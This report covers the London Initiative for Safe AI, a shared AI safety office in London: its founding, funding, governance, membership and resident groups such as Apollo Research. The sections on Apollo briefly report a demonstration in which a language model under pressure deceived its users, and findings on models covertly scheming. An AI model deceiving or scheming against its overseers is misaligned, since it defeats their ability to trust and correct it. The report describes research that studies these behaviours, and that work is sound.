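# The London Initiative for Safe AI and London's AI safety offices

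## Why AI safety researchers share offices

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) is a charity that has run a shared office near Old Street in London since September 2023. Small AI safety organizations and independent researchers work there, and training programmes regularly bring in new cohorts. London has other similar offices, and Oxford and Berkeley, California, had them earlier.

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents or behaviour their developers did not intend. Three strands of it matter for the London offices. Evaluation means judging an AI model's risks by testing what it can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network unaided. Interpretability means explaining a model's behaviour from its internal computations, the numbers it calculates between prompt and answer. Governance research studies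 the rules and institutions around AI, such as laws, technical standards and company policies. The strands overlap, since a regulator who wants to limit a dangerous capability needs somebody to measure it.

The AI safety field is small. In a September 2023 post, *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently started the evaluation organization Apollo Research, assumed that between 100 and 500 people worked full time on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Because so few people are spread across so many employers, the person who best understands a researcher's problem often works for somebody else. This is the basic reason for hubs, which are cities or buildings where many AI safety researchers from different employers work near one another.

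### What an office supplies

In early 2024 Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, the team behind LISA, explained why they thought ordinary workplaces suited AI safety research badly. They gave the examples of a researcher who wants help setting up a package in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, or ten minutes with someone who will look for flaws in a new interpretability idea. At home, the researcher has to message someone and wait, and many people probably don't bother for a ten-minute question. The team also mentioned security, because safety researchers sometimes discuss things they want to keep private, such as an unpublished way around a model's safeguards, and anyone could be sitting at the next desk in a general coworking space.

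The organizations at LISA mostly talked about the people there. In LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, Hobbhahn wrote that talks and conversations over lunch and dinner had led to several research collaborations for Apollo. Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs, an interpretability company, met her first full-time research hire in the office. The hire had come through ARENA, a machine-learning engineering course for safety work. Rumbelow added that members could often personally refer each other to the right people in government and at other laboratories. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with mentors, reported that one of its scholars had taken a job at a LISA member organization.

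Sharing an office can also reduce administrative work. Apollo and BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, both said that LISA had taken logistical work off their hands. New groups have a harder problem, because many funders will only pay a legal entity. The usual solution is fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity holds the grant for a project that has no legal body of its own. Fox and colleagues wanted LISA to offer this and listed it as "upcoming". Researchers did not strictly need an office for it, though. Hobbhahn had already named Rethink Priorities and Effective Ventures as organizations that offered sponsorship and some help with operations.

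LISA picked these testimonials and used them in a funding proposal, so they illustrate what can happen in a shared office but not how often it does. Some of the benefit may not depend on AI safety. Sohaib Imran, a researcher at Lancaster University, estimated in LISA's *Testimonials Individual Researchers* that working at LISA had raised his productivity by nearly 50%. He attributed this partly to feeling accountable with colleagues around, which might happen in any room full of busy people.

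London already had a shared office called LEAH, a 25-desk coworking space that opened in 2022 for people on projects connected with effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good possible that overlaps heavily with AI safety. Arcadia Impact recorded more than 21,000 person-hours there over more than 2,800 visits in the eight and a half months after LEAH moved premises in May 2023. That is about seven and a half hours a visit, so people were using it as a workplace. One anonymous MATS scholar who knew both offices rated LISA above both LEAH and working at home, and valued having other AI safety researchers in the room. The same scholar complained that LISA's high fees kept many people away, which made the network smaller than it could have been.

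### Counterfactual effects

That scholar was comparing LISA with the realistic alternatives. Funders need this comparison to judge LISA's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without LISA.

Hoagy Cunningham's testimonial is a good example because he tried to quantify the benefit of sharing an office. In early 2023 he was a first-time independent researcher living on a grant. He worked in the British Library, where he hardly spoke to anyone and could not stay late or come in at weekends. Around April he moved into a workspace in Moorgate that housed a MATS cohort, a forerunner of LISA. Conversations there about superposition, in which a neural network represents more concepts than it has neurons, led him to think about how to separate those concepts. He emailed his ideas to another researcher, who referred him to Lee Sharkey. Sharkey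 had made progress on a suitable technique, the sparse autoencoder, but had no time to pursue it. Cunningham took it up, and Sharkey became his MATS mentor. The work led to a well-received paper, and Anthropic then offered Cunningham a job.

Cunningham guessed that without the office he would have had perhaps a 50% chance of getting into MATS, and would probably have done another six months or so of independent research before his next shot at a job. By his estimate, then, the office improved his odds of a MATS place, saved him several months and made his work better in the meantime. Those benefits are large for a desk, but much smaller than the claim that LISA produced an Anthropic researcher would imply.

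The effect on the field is harder to determine. If Cunningham had missed out on MATS, someone else would presumably have taken the place, so the field gained only the difference between what the two would have contributed. Sharkey already had the idea, so another researcher might have picked it up later. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the office had never opened, and people who liked an office are not neutral judges of what they would have done without it.

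### The gap between training and a job

In LISA's case for itself, Fox and colleagues placed the bottleneck in turning talented, motivated newcomers into researchers doing valuable work after training. They argued that strong people were finishing MATS or a relevant PhD and then failing to find safety jobs because existing organizations and universities had so few.

Hobbhahn had made much the same argument a few months earlier. He guessed that there were between 2 and 20 times as many able people as places. The low figure included only people who could contribute within a month of starting a job, while the high one included those who could do so within half a year given decent mentoring. He said he had no solid methodology and based the range on Apollo's first hiring round, on watching good candidates fail to get into training programmes and laboratories, and on talking to others who were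 hiring. He also warned that his piece was biased, since he had just founded an organization to fill the gap he described. He sat on LISA's advisory board as well.

People stuck in the gap could apply for a grant and work alone. Hobbhahn thought this suited only a few of them, because it is insecure and almost nobody with a family or an established career will take the risk. Grants were also hard to get that year. Fox and colleagues thought people working alone got less done, and wanted support to go mostly to those who already had mentors or collaborators.

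It isn't obvious that an office helps with a shortage of salaried jobs, since it doesn't pay anyone's salary. LISA's answer was partly that a shared office could help indirectly, by keeping people productive while they lived on grants and introducing them to employers. It could also make it easier to start new organizations that would hire researchers, by helping founders find each other and sparing them the legal work. LISA also hoped to pay some researchers itself through year-long fellowships, which would have filled the gap directly.

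Hobbhahn and LISA both answered the common objection that a few exceptional people produce most of the valuable research and the big laboratories hire them anyway, so helping everyone else achieves little. Hobbhahn replied that nobody can tell in advance who the exceptional people are, and that they do better with a team around them. Fox and colleagues said they would count a resident's move to an industry job as a success, and that industry had no place for many lines of research. These replies are reasonable, but they don't show how good the next few hundred researchers would be, and Hobbhahn's range is too wide to settle that.

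### Earlier offices in Berkeley and Oxford

LISA had earlier examples to copy. Redwood Research, a safety laboratory in Berkeley, created an office called Constellation so that organizations concerned with humanity's long-run future would share knowledge and work together. It took hospitality seriously enough to advertise for a sous chef alongside research staff. *Operations Coordinator*, a later Constellation job advertisement, says the office has an advantage over a conference because it never closes, so relationships have time to develop. *Constellation — Coworking Space* (2023), a notice of a $3 million grant for the office from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), reports that people from roughly 20 organizations were using it by June 2023.

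Some of Open Philanthropy's own staff worked there too. An anonymous 2023 post, *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, objected to this because the funder also paid Redwood for the space and members of Redwood's leadership had personal ties to its grantmakers. The concern applies to any hub, since an office that makes referrals easy to get also seats some applicants near funders while others are on another continent. In *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, Adam Shimi, who wanted to set up an alignment centre in the EU, said that funding was hard to get without a personal recommendation and that staying in the Bay Area or the UK required a visa.

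Lightcone, the organization that runs the discussion forum LessWrong, opened a second Berkeley office in August 2021. Lightcone estimated that the office cost about $110,000 a month to run, including $70,000 for rent and $35,000 for food and drink, but excluding its own staff's time. About 500 to 600 people used the office in total, and more than 100 had more or less permanent access. It closed after 24 March 2023.

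Oliver Habryka, who led Lightcone, wrote that he could not justify the effort and money going into such work. An office speeds up whatever its occupants are doing, and he had come to doubt that the community he was housing did good. The collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose charitable fund had supported Lightcone in 2022, had badly damaged his trust in that community. He also suspected that people worried about AI had sped up its development by helping to found the leading laboratories and inventing techniques that made the products sell.

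His colleague Ben Pace had more practical complaints. He wrote that the office took the team's time and effort and caused them stress, and that looking after two locations made this worse. His complaint about collaboration is more relevant to LISA. As far as he could see, few new projects had come out of collaborations in the office, except between people who already had a long history together. That is close to the opposite of what Apollo and MATS reported from London. Pace had watched his office for a year and a half and had no reason to flatter it, so his observation deserves some weight. But Lightcone housed a broader crowd, and when Pace interviewed 16 of the people who worked there about the closure, he learned of benefits he had not known about.

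FAR AI, a safety research group, was one of the organizations that lost its main office. That same month, it opened a coworking space, FAR Labs, in downtown Berkeley. *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space* reported about 30 people working there some six months later, most of them from four organizations, and *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023) put the number at about 40 in December. FAR AI ran the space at cost or a slight loss. This is limited evidence that at least part of what a shared office does would continue elsewhere if it closed, but Berkeley had people ready to run a replacement, and it still had Constellation.

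The English precedent was Trajan House in Oxford. According to the University of Oxford's *Trajan House*, the university leased about half the building for two research institutes, the Global Priorities Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, which was known for its work on risks of human extinction. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) leased the rest. The charity Effective Ventures operated the office from 2021, and CEA's *Trajan House current goals and updates* lists the Centre for the Governance of AI and the statistics site Our World in Data among its past occupants. Trajan House differed from what LISA's founders wanted, since AI was one of several subjects there and the best-known work was in philosophy or policy.

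### London in mid-2023

London already had many AI researchers. Google DeepMind had its headquarters there, and by early 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had offices there too. Fox and colleagues said that no other city outside the Bay Area could match this. Imperial College and University College London trained computer scientists in the city, and Oxford and Cambridge were a short train ride away. The government had just created a taskforce on advanced AI, whose officials worked within half an hour of most of these people. Fox and colleagues also argued that many capable Londoners wanted to work on safety but could not or would not move to California because of visas, partners or family, and that foreign researchers found British immigration rules easier than American ones.

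London offered AI safety researchers workplaces that were either temporary or open to people in other fields. Open Philanthropy had given Conjecture, a London AI company, $457,380 for office space and support so that a MATS cohort from Berkeley could continue its research in London, and in April 2023 it added $245,000 for the next cohort, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* (2023). Those grants paid for particular groups of scholars. LEAH was open all year, but to people working on anything from global health to animal welfare. When LISA opened in September 2023, Fox and colleagues knew of no other office in London that took only AI safety researchers.

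## How the London Initiative for Safe AI was founded, funded and run

LISA grew out of MATS's operation in London. During the first half of 2023, a cohort of MATS scholars worked in the Moorgate space where Hoagy Cunningham met his collaborators. People who had run MATS in London then set up a year-round office.

In a 2024 proposal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to fund, LISA described Mike Brozowski, Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith as its co-founders. Brozowski had managed business operations for MATS in London, after leading operations at several financial technology firms. Kidd and Smith were the co-directors of MATS and unpaid members of LISA's board. Smith had also worked in operations at Lightcone. James Fox, who was writing up a doctorate in computer science at Oxford, became research director and ran LISA jointly with Brozowski. Joe Murray, another former member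 of the MATS team in London, managed the office from day to day, and Nina Wolff-Ingham, who had a background in hospitality and events, was office manager.

The founders incorporated the company behind LISA on 19 June 2023 and changed its name that October, according to the charity's entry in the Charity Commission register, *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*. The office opened in September 2023, probably in Whitechapel rather than near Old Street. Endole's *Safe Ai London Ltd*, a summary of the company's official filings, gives its registered address until March 2024 as "Lisa, Techspace" on Commercial Road in Whitechapel, about a mile south-east of Old Street.

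Fox and Brozowski's team announced LISA in early 2024. By then the office housed Apollo Research, Leap Labs, BlueDot Impact, ARENA and the extension phase of MATS, which funds selected fellows for further months of research. The team said that it had relied on word of mouth until then, that more people already wanted to come, and that it planned to move somewhere larger. A reader who worked on AI policy commented on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the announcement, welcoming the prospect of a central meeting place. The team replied that the office would probably move to Old Street or Shoreditch "in the coming months". They liked the area because it was near the technology companies at King's Cross and the stations for Cambridge, Oxford and continental Europe.

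LISA moved during 2024. By November it was advertising for a front-of-house coordinator at Old Street, to work from 10am to 7pm for £28,000 to £32,000 a year. The building is at 25 Holywell Row. LISA was still there in 2026, when it gave that address for its *Fireside chat with Will MacAskill*, a public event with one of the founders of effective altruism.

### Becoming a charity

LISA was an ordinary non-profit company for its first sixteen months, until the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, registered it as a charity on 14 January 2025. Its formal purposes are to advance education in AI safety, by supporting and conducting research and informing public debate, and to protect public safety by contributing to the safe development and regulation of AI. Under the first purpose, LISA must publish the useful results of its research. Neither purpose mentions an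 office, so the trustees could close the building and pursue the same aims in another way.

The board had changed well before registration. On 25 July 2024 the company adopted new articles (its governing rules), and Endole records that Fox, Brozowski and Smith resigned as directors the same day. English charities generally can't pay their trustees without special permission, which would explain why the two salaried directors left, but not why Smith, who was unpaid, did. Kidd was the only one of the three co-founders who stayed on the board.

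The Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* listed six trustees in May 2026. The chair was Charles Ciumei, a King's Counsel (a senior barrister), and the others were Kidd, Adam Gleave, David Norman, Andrew Sutton and Connor Campbell. Campbell, the newest, was appointed on 19 March 2026 according to the Commission, or on 23 April according to *Safe Ai London Ltd* on Open Charities, an unofficial directory.

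Two of the six also lead AI safety organizations. Kidd was still co-executive director of MATS in May 2026, according to *Ryan Kidd*, SomoEventFinder's listing for a talk he gave at LISA that month. Gleave was chief executive of FAR AI, which runs the FAR Labs office in Berkeley, when he contributed to LISA's *Testimonials Visiting Researchers*. He wrote that he had spent several days at LISA and that it was helping the British AI safety community to grow. He knew the field well, but he soon became partly responsible for the office he had praised, having joined its board by the end of September 2024.

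Trustees with this experience can tell whether an office is useful to researchers, but they may also face conflicts of interest. MATS has used LISA's space since the beginning, so Kidd has an interest in what LISA charges for it. Trustees usually handle such conflicts by staying out of decisions that affect their own organizations. That is easier with a board of six and an outside chair than it was with the original board, where two of the four directors ran MATS.

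### The search for a chief executive

A month after registration, LISA was looking for its first chief executive, at a salary of £95,000 to £125,000, with more for an exceptional candidate. A reader of the advertisement who asked who had been in charge until then was told that LISA had two leaders, Brozowski for operations and Fox for research. Fox had other commitments in the building, and also published ARENA's call for applicants to its sixth course and its report on the results of the fifth.

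The job was broad for an organization with five full-time staff. LISA wanted someone to decide its future direction, manage the team, raise money, write impact analyses, deal with suppliers and coordinate admissions. It asked for experience as a senior manager or founder, and preferred candidates who knew AI safety and its funders. The deadline was 24 February in the version posted on forums and 28 February in LISA's own copy.

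LISA doesn't seem to have announced whether it filled the job or who got it. The charity register lists trustees but not staff, so a hire wouldn't appear there.

### Who got in and who paid

In 2024 LISA had four kinds of membership: affiliate, visiting, resident and organization. Affiliates could attend talks, workshops and other events, where early speakers included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Visiting members used the office briefly or occasionally. Residents worked there long term and had desks they could use at any hour, meeting rooms, lunch and dinner. Organizations joined as a body and brought their staff.

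Fox, Brozowski and an advisory board decided on applications. The first board members were Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo, Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs, Henry Sleight, Jamie Bernardi and Callum McDougall. LISA described the board members as the leaders of its member organizations. Each organization or programme probably had one seat, since the announcement named five in the office and the board had five members.

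Fox and colleagues said they judged applicants on research competence, agreement with LISA's mission and "cultural fit". Applicants usually needed a record of good AI safety research or a convincing reference, along with signs of humility and curiosity. The team drew on its experience of choosing people for MATS and asked MATS mentors, doctoral supervisors or employers about applicants. This process would have favoured people who had already been through MATS or a relevant PhD over capable software engineers from outside the field, although LISA had given London's supply of such engineers as one reason for locating there.

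The arrangement also let existing members choose who joined them. They had reason to choose carefully, because they would share lunch and unfinished ideas with the newcomers. They might also have been slow to admit a group that competed with them for staff and grants, or one whose approach they thought mistaken. LISA said it would guard against groupthink by supporting many different lines of research, some of which it expected to fail. It has not published how many people applied or how many it turned away, so outsiders cannot check how the policy worked.

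LISA hosted a limited number of short-term visitors for free. Long-term residents paid fees that varied with their circumstances and were meant to cover LISA's costs. Fox and colleagues invited anyone who couldn't afford the fees to get in touch anyway, because they didn't want money to keep good researchers out. The MATS scholar complained that high fees still kept many people away. This could have happened despite the invitation, since some people will see a price and never ask for a discount.

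In the same exchange about the move, Fox and colleagues predicted that many applicants would be researchers visiting from the United States or Europe, or British experts who wanted a desk once or twice a week. The reader had urged them to admit more people who worked on law and politics, and they replied that there was no rigid split between technical and non-technical members.

By December 2025 the choice of memberships had narrowed to two, visiting and organization, according to LISA's *Membership overview*. Visiting membership was for people whose main workplace was elsewhere, and let them use the communal areas, join an online chat group and book a desk. Staff of member organizations could book fixed desks "with resident privileges", and their employers could reserve private rooms and run programmes in the building. LISA could withdraw anyone's membership at its complete discretion, including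 that of individual employees of member organizations and individual programme participants.

If that list was complete, independent researchers could no longer apply directly for a permanent desk. This would be a considerable change for an office whose stated mission still began with "supporting and empowering individual researchers". The change may have been practical, because an organization that rents a room provides steadier income than a researcher living on a six-month grant. Independent researchers could still come as visitors or as part of a programme.

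In September 2025 LISA was recruiting programmes and offered their organizers a full workstation for each participant, 24-hour access, lunchtime talks, a weekly breakfast club and an allowance of credits for meeting rooms and phone booths. It also offered a pantry of breakfast items, fruit and drinks, but did not mention the lunches and dinners that residents had in 2024.

### The budget

The Manifund proposal had three annual budgets for donors to choose from. LISA paid its bills in pounds and converted the amounts to dollars at $1.27 to the pound.

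The "Basic" budget was $1.22 million a year, or about £960,000. It covered LISA's staff and "minimal office functions". The building had room for 120 researchers, so this came to about $10,000 a place. Lightcone's Berkeley office had cost slightly more for a similar number of regular users, not counting staff time. LISA's basic budget was therefore modest for this kind of office, at least if the building was full.

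The "Core" version cost $2.28 million, or $19,000 a place, and added subsidized desks for individual researchers and new organizations. The extra $1.06 million comes to about $9,000 for each of the 120 places. But LISA didn't intend to subsidize everyone, and established organizations could presumably pay for themselves. If half the places had been subsidized, the extra cost would have been nearly $18,000 per subsidized person. LISA didn't say publicly how many people it would subsidize or how much of the rent the basic budget already covered, though it offered donors more detail on request.

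The full version cost $3.74 million and added ten year-long research fellowships. These were for people who had already shown that they could do valuable safety research, for example in MATS or a doctorate. Fellows would have met Fox every two weeks for criticism and advice, and reported on their progress every three months. The ten fellowships would have cost about $100,000 each, or $1 million in total, but the full version cost $1.46 million more than the core one. LISA did not explain the remaining $460,000 in the proposal, though it might have been for extra staff, research expenses or a reserve.

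LISA said it needed at least 12 months of funding and would have liked longer, because its members cared about stability. An organization deciding whether to move in wants to know that the office will still be open the following year.

### Grants from Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy made four grants to LISA that are public, worth about $3.44 million in total.

| Amount | Value in dollars | Purpose | Date of award |
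|---|---|---|---|
| $237,000 | $237,000 | General support | Not stated |
| £640,000 over two years | $821,248 | Coworking space in London | Not stated, but by May 2024 |
| £563,600 | $739,105 | General support | July 2024 |
| £1,268,000 | $1,647,005 | General support | March 2025 |

The grants are easy to confuse because three of them were for general support and the funder's notices refer to one another only by date. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) describes the largest as following support in July 2024, which fits the £563,600 grant. The notice for that earlier award mentions a grant of November 2023. The two-year grant can't be the July one, since Open Philanthropy had already published it by May. The $237,000 grant is also separate; Open Philanthropy classed it under risks from advanced AI, while the others came from its programme for building up the community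 that works on global catastrophes.

The November 2023 grant could be either the $237,000 or the two-year grant. The $237,000 fits better, because LISA said in its proposal that Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants, a fund set up to make quick awards, had paid for its first six months. A two-year grant made that November would have lasted well beyond that period.

Open Philanthropy did not say which of the three budgets it was funding, but LISA probably ran on something like the basic budget at first and moved towards the core one in 2025. If the July 2024 grant was for one year and LISA spent the two-year grant evenly, the two grants together would have supplied about £884,000 a year, or $1.12 million at the proposal's exchange rate, slightly less than the basic budget. On the same assumptions, the March 2025 grant would have raised the annual figure to about $2 million, short of the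 $2.28 million for subsidized desks. Fees and other donors would have added to both amounts.

The fellowships appear never to have run. When LISA described its work to candidates for chief executive in early 2025, it called the shared office its primary project and listed six programmes that used it, all belonging to other organizations. It didn't mention fellowships of its own or the fiscal sponsorship that had been "upcoming" a year before.

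### The first accounts

The company filed its first accounts in March 2025, covering the period from its incorporation to 30 June 2024. According to Endole's summary, LISA had five employees, total assets of £517,000 and debts of £214,000, leaving net assets of £303,000. Only £26,000 of its assets was cash in the bank, enough for about ten days of spending at the rate in the basic budget.

LISA's finances were probably healthier than its cash balance suggests. The summary doesn't break down the other £491,000 of assets, which could have included a deposit on the new building, rent paid in advance, or money that funders had promised but not yet sent. Open Philanthropy awarded the £563,600 the following month. Even so, with so little cash, LISA relied on the next payment arriving on time.

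The accounts leave out turnover, as small companies' accounts often do, so outsiders cannot work out how much LISA earned from fees or what share of its income came from grants. The accounts for the year to June 2025, due by the end of March 2026, matter more than the first set because they cover the first full year after the expansion.

### Relying on one grantmaker

Open Philanthropy is the only funder whose contributions to LISA are public in any detail. Lightspeed Grants helped fund the first six months. LISA also said in 2024 that it was applying to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaking scheme backed largely by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Members' fees brought in an unknown amount. When LISA advertised for a chief executive, it listed "widening the donor base" among the duties and asked for experience of raising money from several other sources, including Longview Philanthropy,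 Founders Pledge and government schemes.

LISA's funding could stop. Lightcone had lost a major supporter when FTX collapsed, and a grantmaker can also change its priorities. Losing a research grant ends one project, but if LISA couldn't pay its rent, every organization in the building would have to find somewhere else to work at once. Fees protect against this only if the members' own money comes from sources other than LISA's funders. Open Philanthropy had already paid for MATS's space in London before LISA existed, so some of the fees may have come from Open Philanthropy grants too.

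People who depend on the same funder for their salaries and desks may hesitate to criticize its views on which research matters. LISA's policy of admitting many kinds of research works against this. LISA's trustees and managers decided who got a desk, and there is no public evidence that Open Philanthropy influenced them, but applicants could still guess what the funder liked.

On the other hand, relying on one large donor saves a small team a lot of time. With five staff, LISA could hardly have run an office for 120 people and also raised money from dozens of donors. Two of the three later grants were for general support, which LISA could spend as it chose, and the third lasted two years. Open Philanthropy also gave LISA another, larger grant in March 2025, after seeing the office at work for eighteen months, which is mild evidence in LISA's favour. The evidence would be stronger if the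 funder had published its reasons, but in its notices it only describes what LISA does.

LISA was still holding events in May 2026, fourteen months after the last of these grants. If that grant was meant to cover one year, either Open Philanthropy renewed it or LISA found money elsewhere.

### The goals for 2026

In early 2024 Fox and colleagues set out their two-year goals for LISA. They wanted it to become a leading research centre where people had done important work. They wanted its member organizations to become more productive and better known, and its former residents to hold key jobs in industry, universities and government. They also wanted LISA to help produce new lines of research, new researchers and new organizations.

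None of these goals had a numerical target. One reader of the announcement complained that the plan described a route to impact but did not specify who would do what by when, and suggested a critical-path schedule like the one NASA used for the Apollo programme. Such a schedule would suit an office badly, because nobody can plan which conversation will lead to a paper. But LISA could have set targets for things it controlled, such as how many desks it filled or how many residents found research jobs.

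LISA survived its first two years, moved to a larger building and became a charity. In early 2024 it named ten outside universities and organizations whose researchers worked remotely from its office, and said there were others. A year later it counted more than 50 such affiliations. LISA has not published how many people currently work there, so there is no figure to compare with the 120 places it planned. In April 2025 it listed Apollo, Leap Labs and BlueDot as organizations in the building, alongside several training programmes. LISA's 2026 events calendar included hackathons with BlueDot, research talks and the conversation with MacAskill, for which more than 120 people had signed up.

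The research record is harder to credit to LISA. Its proposal listed five recent papers by authors who mainly worked from the office. They included *The Reversal Curse*, which showed that a language model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A", and the sparse autoencoder paper from Cunningham's project. Four of the five appeared in September 2023, the month LISA opened, and the fifth in early October, so the authors must have done nearly all of the work elsewhere. Some may have done it in the Moorgate space, which would support the case for shared offices in general, but the papers can't show what LISA added.

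Anyone adding up the achievements of London's AI safety organizations could also count the new lines of research twice, once for LISA and once for MATS. LISA said its residents had helped to develop six of them "as part of the MATS extension program", including sparse autoencoders and developmental interpretability, which studies how a model's internal structure forms during training. MATS had chosen those researchers and found them mentors.

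LISA also reported that former residents had gone to Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the government's AI Safety Institute and various universities. It didn't say how many had done so, or how many others had left without finding a safety job. LISA hoped that some of these people would otherwise have had careers outside AI safety, which a list of employers can't show. Testing that would require asking residents about their plans when they arrived and again after they left.

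Catalyze Impact, which helps people start new organizations, was using the office by early 2025. LISA had no fiscal sponsorship to offer, so it probably helped new organizations mostly with space and introductions.

LISA promised in 2024 to evaluate its residents' impact routinely, and a year later it made impact analyses part of the chief executive's job. It doesn't appear to have published any. Even a short analysis giving the number of residents each year and where they went next would be better evidence of LISA's impact than the testimonials.

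## Apollo Research and Leap Labs at the office

Apollo Research and Leap Labs were the two research organizations among LISA's first members. Both had started earlier in 2023, and their chief executives both recommended the office to its funders. Apollo became one of the best-known groups testing AI models for deception. Leap stayed very small and turned from AI safety to finding patterns in scientific data.

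### Apollo Research

*Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, beren and colleagues, 2023) launched the organization at the end of May 2023, about three months before LISA opened. Seven people signed the post, including Lee Sharkey. Hoagy Cunningham had taken up Sharkey's idea for separating a neural network's concepts.

Apollo focused on deception, in which a model hides from its overseers that its aims differ from its developers'. The founders wanted to study both models' behaviour and their internal computations. They planned to use the results to audit AI companies' models and advise lawmakers. Apollo had some starter funding and estimated that it could use another $4 million to $6 million (Apollo Research, 2023).

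Apollo Research had no legal entity at first and worked as a fiscally sponsored project of Rethink Priorities. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* records a start-up grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023, and its *Apollo Research general support* records a later grant of $2,178,700. Apollo also raised money on Manifund, where some donors apparently thought it expensive compared with independent researchers. Apollo replied that its budget included costs that independent researchers usually left out of their applications, such as computing, pensions, visas and an office.

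Before LISA opened, Apollo Research was recruiting people to start between September and November 2023. Its notice listed eight staff: three leaders, two evaluations researchers, an interpretability researcher, an interpretability engineer, and one person working on policy. Apollo hoped to make three to seven more offers, depending on funding.

Apollo became well known quickly. It built a demonstration for the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 in which a language model under pressure deceived the people it was working for (Apollo Research, 2024). The BBC and Bloomberg covered it. A year later, OpenAI let Apollo test its o1 model before its public release. TIME, The Times and TechCrunch were among the outlets that reported Apollo's findings on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend (Apollo Research, *18-month update*, 2024).

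Apollo Research kept its access to unreleased models, which few outsiders get to test. It says in *About Apollo*, a history of the organization, that it ran evaluations for all the major AI companies in 2025. At the end of that year, it was hiring someone to run a round of tests every couple of weeks. In 2026 CEPA, a policy institute, named Apollo and Berkeley's METR as examples of specialist evaluators.

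In January 2026 Apollo left its fiscal sponsor and became a public benefit corporation, a type of American for-profit company committed to a public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) said that a non-profit would struggle to meet the growing demand for Apollo's work. The venture firm 50Y led the company's first investment round. The new company bought the non-profit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer, and expected to keep using philanthropic funding for part of its governance work and some of its research.

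Investors may want Apollo to favour commercial products over research that doesn't sell. To guard against this, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. The first of these directors was Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster. Independent directors would hold one of the three seats the board had at the time, and two of six after an expansion. Apollo didn't say whether they could block a decision the other directors supported.

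Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes work on scheming, monitoring and governance. The scheming researchers had shifted their focus from testing current models to predicting whether future ones will scheme. The monitoring team was building Watcher, a product that tracks AI coding agents and blocks harmful actions. In late 2026, Apollo Research described a four-month pilot with OpenAI in which six evaluators would cover training, testing and OpenAI's internal use of its models.

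By May 2026, Apollo had a San Francisco office with three people and wanted at least ten there by the end of the year. It planned to open another office in Washington, DC, in June. Apollo's later account of its history mentions the San Francisco opening but not a Washington one, so it's unclear whether the Washington office opened on time. An undated listing on the job site Welcome to the Jungle gives Apollo between 21 and 100 employees, compared with eight in mid-2023.

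### Leap Labs

Jessica Rumbelow and Jugal Patel founded Leap Labs in 2023. Rumbelow had been using AI to analyse pathology images and wanted to know what her models had learned. According to MATS's *Jessica Rumbelow*, she had co-written a post while a MATS scholar on "SolidGoldMagikarp", one of the odd text strings that made language models behave erratically.

In its launch post, Leap Labs called itself a for-profit company incorporated in the United States. It also had a British company, which CorpSignals' *Leap Laboratories Ltd* dates to 23 February 2023. The two founders started with much less grant money than Apollo. AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Jessica Rumbelow* records $195,000 in April 2023 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which the same grantmakers ran. Open Philanthropy's *Leap Labs interpretability research* adds an undated grant of $230,000. Together these came to about a ninth of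 the total of Open Philanthropy's two grants to Apollo.

Leap also raised venture capital. *Leap Labs*, a careers page from the investment firm Speedinvest, lists it among the companies in the firm's network. Extruct AI's *Leap Laboratories Analysis* puts the investment at $3 million but dates it to 1 January 2023, before the British company existed. The date is probably a placeholder, and the amount may not be reliable either.

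Leap Labs originally expected to sell access to a "universal interpretability engine" that would take in almost any model and explain in understandable terms what the model had learned. A reader asked whether the company had considered becoming a public benefit corporation, the form Apollo adopted three years later. The reply described how Leap would earn money but did not address the suggestion.

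Another reader objected to the launch post's description of scientific discovery as "an important side quest". He thought that methods for extracting new knowledge from AI could make AI more capable as well as safer, and that calling such work safety research might be "safety washing". Leap answered that it wanted to use these methods only on narrow systems, which learn from one kind of data. The reader accepted that narrow systems posed little risk, but still thought the methods might be risky.

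Scientific discovery, once a side quest for Leap Labs, became its business. By September 2024 the company was telling job applicants that it used interpretability "to accelerate scientific discovery from data". In 2025 it named agricultural biology and materials science as its first two markets. Its product, the Discovery Engine, searches a dataset for patterns and provides statistical evidence for them. It still relies on interpretability, but to learn about crops or materials rather than to check whether an AI system is safe.

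Leap never grew much. An undated Leap Labs company page lists a team of four. The British company was still active in 2026, and it most recently reported three employees and current assets of about £27,000, though the American company may have held more of the money.

### When each organization was in the building

Apollo was in the office within about two months of LISA's opening. Shortly before the November 2023 summit, a Prospect reporter working on the article *Can we make AI safe* met Hobbhahn at a co-working space in Whitechapel that housed Apollo and several other AI safety teams. The article didn't name LISA, but the description and district both fit.

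Programme advertisements in 2026 still listed Apollo at LISA. LASR Labs, a London research programme recruiting for that summer, described the office as a hub for people from Apollo, BlueDot, ARENA and Pivotal. Such lists can be out of date, and programmes have a reason to name well-known neighbours.

Apollo's own job advertisements confirm that it was in the same building as LISA. In an advertisement online in May 2024, Apollo wrote that its office shared a building with the "London AI safety hub (ex SERI MATS office)". *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, from October 2025, and *Security Operations Engineer*, from February 2026, say the same of LISA by name. Apollo presented itself as LISA's neighbour, while LISA counted it as a member. Both descriptions could be accurate, since member organizations could reserve private rooms, but Apollo may also have rented its own space.

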